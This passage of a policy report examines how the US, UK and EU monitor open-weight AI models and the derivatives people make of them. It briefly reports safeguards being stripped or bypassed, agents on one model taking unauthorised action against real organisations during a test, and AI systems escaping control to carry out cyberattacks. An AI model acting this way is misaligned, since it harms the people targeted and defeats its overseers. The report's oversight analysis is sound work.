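Many organisations want the centre to have more funding. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including a software trade association, two universities and several AI safety groups, asked House appropriators to increase the centre's budget (ARI, 2026). They pointed out that it gets $10 million of the $55 million that NIST spends on AI. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money. The company may be sincere, and it may also prefer being inspected by a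 federal body that has no powers to being regulated by a state that has some.

Staffing is harder to judge from outside. ABC News mentions departures but doesn't say how many. Even with new money, the centre would need time to replace experienced evaluators, whom AI companies can pay much more. The bill discussed below would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire.

### Who decides what it publishes

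The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days, and a replacement left after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. ABC News describes the second departure as a resignation, but *Khanna Raises Alarm* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, cites reports that the White House ousted both leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls.

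*Khanna Raises Alarm* summarises a letter of 13 August to the commerce secretary from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. Khanna's main complaint was that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, such as those it had published for Kimi K2 Thinking. The published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the summary on GLM-5.2 contain no such findings. Khanna also cited reports that the centre had been blocked from publishing model assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies.

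In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two anonymous former officials. It also stated that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping if it means that publication ended in the summer, when Congress began asking about it. The centre and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. On 17 September the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills, which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recorded the assessment's publication twelve days later.

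So the centre published at least one solo assessment after Khanna's letter. No later one appears in the accounts above, and the Associated Press may have meant the weeks since September, or reports on American models. Either way, the pattern should worry anyone who wants a monitor to warn the public. The centre still published findings that a Chinese model is dangerous, but reportedly did not publish others. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

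Some people think that being close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence could help somewhat, because a private warning that a new model can break into hospital networks is more useful if it reaches somebody who can give orders to other agencies. The argument about money is weaker, since the administration had already asked for $28 million months before anyone reported the new arrangement. A warning to the White House also doesn't help the start-up that has built its product on Sorrel unless the White House passes it on. Critics quoted in the same story fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry.

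A government can protect a testing body from this by giving the director a fixed term, setting a deadline for publishing each assessment, and requiring a written reason for withholding one. The centre currently has no law of its own, so the administration can rename it, redirect it or leave it without a leader.

### What the law allows

The centre cannot compel anyone to do anything. It tests closed models by agreement with their developers, and tests open models without needing permission.

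Congress is considering a bill that would make the centre's existence more secure but would not give it more power. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, which would establish the centre in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody yet knew what the centre's work would cost. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

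The committee vote is the last step reported. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again. At the same meeting, the committee approved another bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems. The programme could become a good channel for warnings about open models if someone found flaws and reported them.

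The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a broader, bipartisan discussion draft, would have the centre evaluate AI systems, follow trends in AI progress and write guidelines, using information that is public or that companies volunteer. The government would license private auditors to carry out compulsory inspections of the largest developers, and the centre would analyse the auditors' reports.

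That arrangement would cover few of the people who make derivatives. The draft defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one and had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. It treats releasing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", a change serious enough to call for a new risk assessment. In that case, the developer would have to assess the risks of Sorrel's release at the time, but nobody would have to be monitoring Sorrel a year later.

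Other parts of the government do have powers, so the centre could test while another department acts. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). But the ban names a company, and a DeepSeek derivative under an American start-up's name doesn't look like a DeepSeek product. To enforce the ban properly, the department needs somebody who can trace which models derive from DeepSeek's.

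### The review that leaves out open models

The government also has a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release, but open models are apparently exempt. The programme's details are secret. When the Protect Democracy Project sued for documents, the government withheld all 30 records it found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026, according to a note in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

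MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had hinted at export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. On MacCarthy's account, the campaigners won more than they needed to prevent those restrictions.

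MacCarthy thinks that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea, but that ordinary use of an open model carries the same foreseeable risks as ordinary use of a closed one. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test, because of an outside tester's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be odd if releasing the weights exempted 1.2 from the scrutiny that 1.1 deserved.

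Reviewers of an open model could remove its safeguards themselves and test the result. This would answer the usual objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone who wants to misuse it will remove the safeguards that were tested. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a new model on their outputs. That answer is weaker, because a company can watch what customers fine-tune on its servers and close their accounts.

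MacCarthy would then ban models that fail testing. Critics object that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a hub or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. A ban would keep a dangerous model out of ordinary products and away from casual troublemakers, but it would do little to stop a competent gang that already had a copy.

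Industry's case for open models is mainly about cost and choice. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2 December 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance saw benefits across many industries, including lower AI costs. MacCarthy agrees that open models help competition because small companies can adapt them. These are good reasons not to ban open models, but they are weak objections to testing them, because testing a public file doesn't take it away from anyone. The companies may reasonably fear that a review is the first step towards a ban, and MacCarthy does want it to be.

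The exemption matters less for a monitor than it seems to, because the centre can download an open model on the day it appears. But the centre loses the time before release, when a developer could still fix a problem or decide to withhold the weights.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The seven-month investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees looked at where the models came from, how they were trained, and whether American companies had a decent alternative to cheap Chinese models and expensive American ones.

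In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warn that companies can rename a model and build it into their products without disclosing its origin. They compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove, and conclude that finding a model's derivatives is much harder than finding a radio on a mast. They found that Chinese models are already in wide use, but much of this use is hard to track because people can download the weights without dealing with the developer.

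DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those it had spent at least $5,000 each on running. It could replace most of them almost at once, but one that was embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. DoorDash might therefore still be using that model months after a monitor found a serious fault in it.

The report also gives a price for removing safeguards from a leading open model. Bot Mutiny reports that the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model fell from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but it is more than four times the $1,000 per altered version in the monitoring budget above. If all 250 altered versions cost as much, the budget for them would rise from $250,000 to $1.1 million. Most would cost less, since few base models are as large as Zhipu's.

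The foreword cites attacks in South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The committees rely on public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. This is some evidence that criminals now use open models for serious attacks, but weaker evidence that monitoring the models would have prevented these ones. The attacker combined a model with a separate tool that directed its steps, so a monitor that tested the model alone might have underestimated what the two could do together.

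The recommendations that follow are in five groups, and the most relevant here is headed "Know What Is Running". Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises twelve proposals, three of which fit that heading: a standard for recording where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials", and the systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A bill of materials lists a product's components, so compiling it would fall mostly to the companies that build and sell AI products. The evaluation would presumably fall to the government, and the centre is the natural choice, but neither Smalley's summary nor Bot Mutiny's mentions which agency would do it or who would pay.

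A list of ingredients is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest. Many uploaders on Hugging Face already leave the parent field blank, and a seller who could lose a federal contract by naming a Chinese parent would have a stronger motive to do so. The committees also want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress agreed, federal purchasing officers would have to check suppliers' claims, and comparing weights is the best way to do it. They might pay for tracing as a routine cost of procurement, which would provide a modest but steady source of money that few other parts of monitoring have.

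### Which models get watched

Every solo evaluation of an open model described above concerns a Chinese model and uses American ones for comparison. This focus partly reflects Congress's instructions. The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Congress provided $10 million for 2026 with instructions to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's frontier models and estimate how far behind they are. The 2027 request promises more such work and gives as one aim America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in September would have the government promote American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

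There is a sensible case for starting with Chinese models. The House committees found that they accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading hub, and that the best American open model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If the centre can test only a few open models, it makes sense to test the strongest, and most of those are Chinese. GLM-5.3 deserved the attention because Fasano and colleagues, who work for the rival American developer Anthropic, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts with simple techniques.

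But non-Chinese models made up the other 59 per cent of downloads, and Google's models alone had more than 80,000 derivatives by the summer. An American model stripped of its safeguards is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one of the same ability. Cursor's Composer 2 also showed that a model's nationality becomes harder to determine as people build on each other's work. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan is better on this point than current practice, since it would have the centre evaluate American systems as well as those of "foreign competitors".

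The rivalry with China also affects which questions the centre asks. To estimate how far China is behind, it needs a good measurement of the best Chinese model every few months, which is roughly what it produces. That estimate doesn't show which of several thousand altered copies of a model has become dangerous or who is using it, and a monitor needs to know both.

The results may also be less persuasive abroad. A government agency whose budget request promises dominance over foreign competitors will have trouble convincing a developer in Beijing or a bank in Jakarta that its criticism of a Chinese model is impartial. Choosing the benchmarks in advance helps, as does agreement with the British results on GLM-5.2. It would help more if the centre published an equally blunt assessment of an American open model with its safeguards removed, while the developer was still promoting the model.

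## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart to the American centre, comes closest to being a public monitor of leading open models. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included open-source systems in its scope. In a 2025 letter published by the UK Parliament, the responsible minister instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

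AISI now runs the same hacking tests on the strongest open and closed models and publishes how far behind the open models are. So far, it has named only three open models in these results.

### The July 2026 study

AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 but first published a comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the open model most capable of hacking when it was released. The testers looked for the older closed model that each one matched in hacking skill, then counted the months between the two releases.

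Half of the study consisted of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

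The other half was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI calls The Last Ones. Unlike the short tasks, it tests whether a model can keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and tended to stall around the eleventh step. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

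AISI concluded that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose gap on the simulated network must be more than seven months. Outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed, because the 2025 tests were internal and AISI doesn't name the models it used. The new estimate is at least close to the five to seven months that AISI official Andrew Strait gave a month earlier, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

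AISI admits several limits. The testers did not tune their software to the open models, so the study probably slightly understates what those models can do. Nobody defends the simulated network, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. AISI also has only a few such networks. When a model stalls in one, the testers can't tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long task. AISI therefore treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

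Low-budget tests can also mislead. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). But when AISI ran its full set of 96 short tasks with twenty times as many tokens per task, the open models still matched the same closed ones, so the comparison looks more reliable than the scores themselves.

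The study can't show how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had recorded.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment on 23 July, so defenders had a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

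The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome's software. A model earns credit for each stage it completes on the way to a working attack. Kimi scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

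On the 32-step network, Kimi reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate matters, because a criminal can attack many companies and needs only some of the attacks to work. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

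Closed models had first completed one of AISI's simulated attacks only that spring, so Kimi was about three months behind in what it could do at all. It was further behind in what it could do reliably, a difference that a single figure for the gap doesn't show.

Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers could use Kimi without modification, but they needed versions of the American models with the safeguards switched off.

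The assessment is preliminary. Because of how Kimi was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of tests. Its overall score has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. AISI had promised to test Kimi on the same basis as the other two models once its weights were released. The joint assessment covers the simulated network, but AISI had listed no results for the short tasks by late October.

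### What the series leaves out

AISI's latest hacking test, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out on 1 December. It introduced a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately built route for attackers. AISI tested three closed models from OpenAI, and two of them broke through. Between the summer and late October, AISI listed no new measurement of the gap between open and closed models, and the summer's figures can't show how an open model would do on the new network.

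This emphasis makes sense given AISI's purpose, which is to keep frontier progress from surprising the government. AISI sells nothing and has no model of its own to protect, so it has little to lose by reporting a fault. But ministers mostly want to hear about the most powerful new system, which is usually closed, and AISI has little reason to spend a week on one of the many fine-tunes of an old model.

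The series also covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about anything else. A model that stalls at step 11 of a network attack might still give good advice on growing a biological virus.

In its published work, AISI studies only derivatives that researchers make in the laboratory. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), AISI worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford to train language models on data without text about potentially dangerous biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to put that knowledge back. AISI reports that this filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such attacks as defences added after training. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering was also effective in open models that work with proteins, but didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning.

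AISI has published no tests of the derivatives that other people upload, and its public list of work includes nothing on tracing them. It may do some of this privately.

### What following derivatives would add

For hacking, a search for copies with their safeguards removed would be of limited use, because someone who removes them gains little. Safeguards barely interfered when AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and they didn't stop Kimi K3 either.

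The derivatives most worth finding are the ones that have gained a skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers gave small open models extra training in persuasion, after which the models could rival larger and more expensive ones. If similar training in hacking had taken GLM-5.2 from step 11 to step 17, it would have matched Kimi K3 on that test, perhaps weeks before Kimi K3 came out, and AISI's series would not have shown it. The gap of four to seven months describes models as their developers released them, so the best altered version may be closer to the frontier.

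Compressed copies matter because they let more people run a model. A hacking model that fits on a laptop is more useful to a small gang than a slightly better one that needs a rack of expensive chips. A monitor could measure how much compression reduces a model's skill.

The case for monitoring derivatives is stronger in biology. If a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the original model lacks that knowledge, so its test results will be reassuring. But those results don't cover a version that someone later uploads with the knowledge restored. AISI has a good idea of what to look for from its own experiments.

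AISI also has some experience monitoring a large public collection of software. It has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what work people give to agents. In related work for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it tracked new tools monthly and used a language model, with people checking the results, to sort more than 1,000 finance tools by how much freedom they gave an agent. A similar method would work for collecting models' metadata and choosing which models to screen. AISI has also released optstop, a program that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which could make the screening cheaper.

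### Money, staff and computers

AISI could afford full monitoring. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. A year's monitoring, estimated above at $11.2 million, would cost about £8.4 million at the May 2026 exchange rate, or roughly an eighth of the budget.

AISI's funding is also fairly secure because British spending reviews set budgets for several years at a time, whereas the American centre depends on annual funding from Congress. The 2025 review allocated £240 million to AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

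Staff would be harder to find. AISI has approximately 200 staff, according to an official advertisement for its director on Jobsgopublic, and it says more than 100 of them are technical. The monitoring budget above needs 38 people, 33 of them in technical jobs, which could be almost a third of AISI's technical staff. Hiring that many would take time. The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. AISI could start with metadata and tracing, which need only three people.

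It would also need very secure computers. During a routine hacking test at AISI in the summer of 2026, AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model, took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident, and in October it described the security changes it had made and what remained to be done. A monitor that tested a thousand altered models a year, many of them without safeguards, would run this sort of risk every week.

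### Inside the Cabinet Office

AISI is part of the government it advises. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The move should help a warning reach the prime minister quickly. But the Cabinet Office is also in charge of the national AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use more AI, so a finding that reflects badly on a popular model may be unwelcome there. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that reorganisations take twelve months, which is "an eternity in AI", and Computer Weekly reports that the peer asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. AISI continued to publish regularly through the autumn,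 which is a good sign.

The government's promised AI bill would have given AISI more distance from ministers by making it an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Without such a law, ministers can move AISI or change its priorities whenever they like. The 2025 instruction to test open models was sensible, but another minister could withdraw it.

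The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee has struggled to arrange a meeting with AISI. Its chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when members would be unavailable.

AISI also depends on companies' goodwill for access to closed models, and companies can withdraw it. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a new research partnership with Google DeepMind and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements with the British government. AISI added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

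AISI can test open models without that goodwill, but the partnerships could still make people doubt its results. Its partners compete with Moonshot and Zhipu, and both Google and OpenAI release open models themselves. A developer in Beijing might reasonably ask whether AISI would be as blunt about OpenAI's gpt-oss as it was about Kimi K3. There is some evidence that it would be, since AISI announced in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

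Secrecy is a bigger problem for a public monitor. The Star reports that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't identify the models or companies behind its results, and it withholds the methods for high-risk tests. Withholding those methods is reasonable because they could help an attacker. Leaving out the name of an open model is harder to justify, because a company that has built a product on the model can't act on a warning that doesn't name it. The July study named its models, and a monitor should do the same.

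### What AISI can do with a bad result

AISI has no regulatory power, which is a serious weakness when it wants to test a closed model. Open weights suit it well because the developer can't refuse access or change the model during testing. AISI can also fine-tune the model itself and repeat a test years later with better methods. It tested Kimi K3 before the weights came out, so it had to work around the hosting arrangements.

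AISI can get the government to warn people quickly when it finds something dangerous. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. On 15 April, two ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing threat of AI-assisted attacks (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the letter to AISI's test results. But Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, so businesses had time to prepare. If a developer releases an equally capable model with open weights, attackers can download it before the government issues a warning.

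AISI can also tell the developer about the weaknesses it finds. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models to find them, says that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Moonshot could fix the next Kimi, but not the copies people already have. AISI has announced no agreement with Moonshot or Zhipu.

Other governments could share the work. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI has agreements with the American centre and Singapore's institute and coordinates an international network of similar bodies. Each member could monitor the derivatives of a few model families, which would spread the cost and make the results harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. If a member found a dangerous file, AISI could still only ask the hub to remove it.

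The British government has been promising a stronger law since 2024, when Labour's manifesto pledged binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In 2026, Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a Burnham government should keep the promise. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in Parliament whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She pointed out that AISI's pre-release testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

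In October, the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). By 1 December, Burnham was calling for urgent international agreement (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). A British bill now seems likely to come later, if at all.

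Even the law that Labour promised, which would cover only a handful of powerful companies, would do little about open models. Most of the leading ones come from China, and the people who make derivatives operate on far too small a scale to be covered. It would help more to let AISI order hubs and cloud companies that serve British customers to stop supplying a model that has failed a published test. People usually worry that companies would stop volunteering their models if AISI had such powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The worry mostly disappears with open models, because AISI can test the weights without the developer's cooperation.

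## The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it for refusing, which neither AISI nor the American centre can do. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) under the EU's AI Act.

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They could be very useful against the developer of a dangerous open model but are nearly useless against people who alter one, mostly because of one of the Commission's own guidelines.

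### From monitoring to fines

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. *Article 89*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, lets the Office take the actions it needs to monitor providers' compliance. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The start-up that sells a coding assistant based on Sorrel could therefore report Sorrel's developer. Such complaints are a cheap source of warnings, although a company has some reason to keep quiet about faults in its own product.

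The next step is an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or is powerful enough for the Act's strictest rules. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The Commission can then use its other powers but doesn't have to.

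Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. For an open model, this gives the Commission more than it could get by downloading the weights, which don't include the developer's internal test results.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. Testers can demand the weights, the computers that host the model and every kind of access the provider's staff have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing.

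Testing an open model doesn't require most of that, but the formal evaluation still matters. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious concern. A damning report from AISI or a university would not be enough by itself.

Article 93 also covers orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making any of these demands, the Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's commitments legally binding. In an emergency it can act on preliminary evidence of a breach, for example by stopping a model from going on the market. This may be its most valuable power over open models, since an order issued before release can still keep the weights off the internet.

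Fines come last, and the European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Christoph also gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to all offences.

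### Four months of questions

The Office sent its first formal demands for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not name the recipients. The security questions covered how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they track a model's use after release, both of which matter to a monitor.

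In September the Commission reminded developers through a spokesman that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped human control. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

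The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, calling on the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and the removal of models. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps.

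This caution is deliberate. Before August, the European Commission described technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. That approach is reasonable for a company that responds to the Commission. All the cases with named companies involve closed models, though some of the copyright questions probably went to developers of open ones.

The Office also depends heavily on what companies report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If an anonymous uploader's derivative model causes harm, there may be no such post to alert the Office.

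### Which open models the Act covers

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. If these providers are outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a European representative.

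To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its design and information on how to use it. The licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, and the developer can't make money from it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that charging for commercial use ends the exemption. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also ends it, unless the purpose is strictly security.

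The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they give the weights away. A model has systemic risk if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the number of calculations, *C*, as

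*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. If Sorrel has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, then *C* is about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the line.

Some very capable models could fall below the threshold. Many large open models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to train them. A model that used 40 billion parameters for each token, trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, would need about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half the threshold, however many parameters it had in total. The Commission can still place such a model under the strict rules, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel, but somebody first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

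Once those rules apply to a model, the law comes close to requiring its developer to pay for continuous monitoring. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including after release. It also does not let providers avoid the rules by citing a model's safeguards, which is sensible when anyone can remove those safeguards.

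But the guidelines treat later changes as part of the same model only if the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, makes them. Sorrel's developer would have to keep assessing Sorrel, and could hardly ignore the foreseeable danger that people will remove its safeguards. But anticipating that general danger is much easier than tracking several hundred derivatives made by strangers.

Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This later deadline covers many of the models that people are still modifying.

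### When a derivative gets its own provider

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified model, with duties of their own. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Sorrel, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Suppose the hospital software firm trains Sorrel on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. Training on those 15 million tokens takes 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations. To reach the threshold, the firm would need more than two billion letters.

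| Change to Sorrel | Calculations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital firm trains it on medical letters | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% |
| Somebody spends $4,400 on removing its safeguards | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.05% |
| The start-up trains it on 100 billion tokens of code | 6 × 10²² | 1.5% |
| Threshold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

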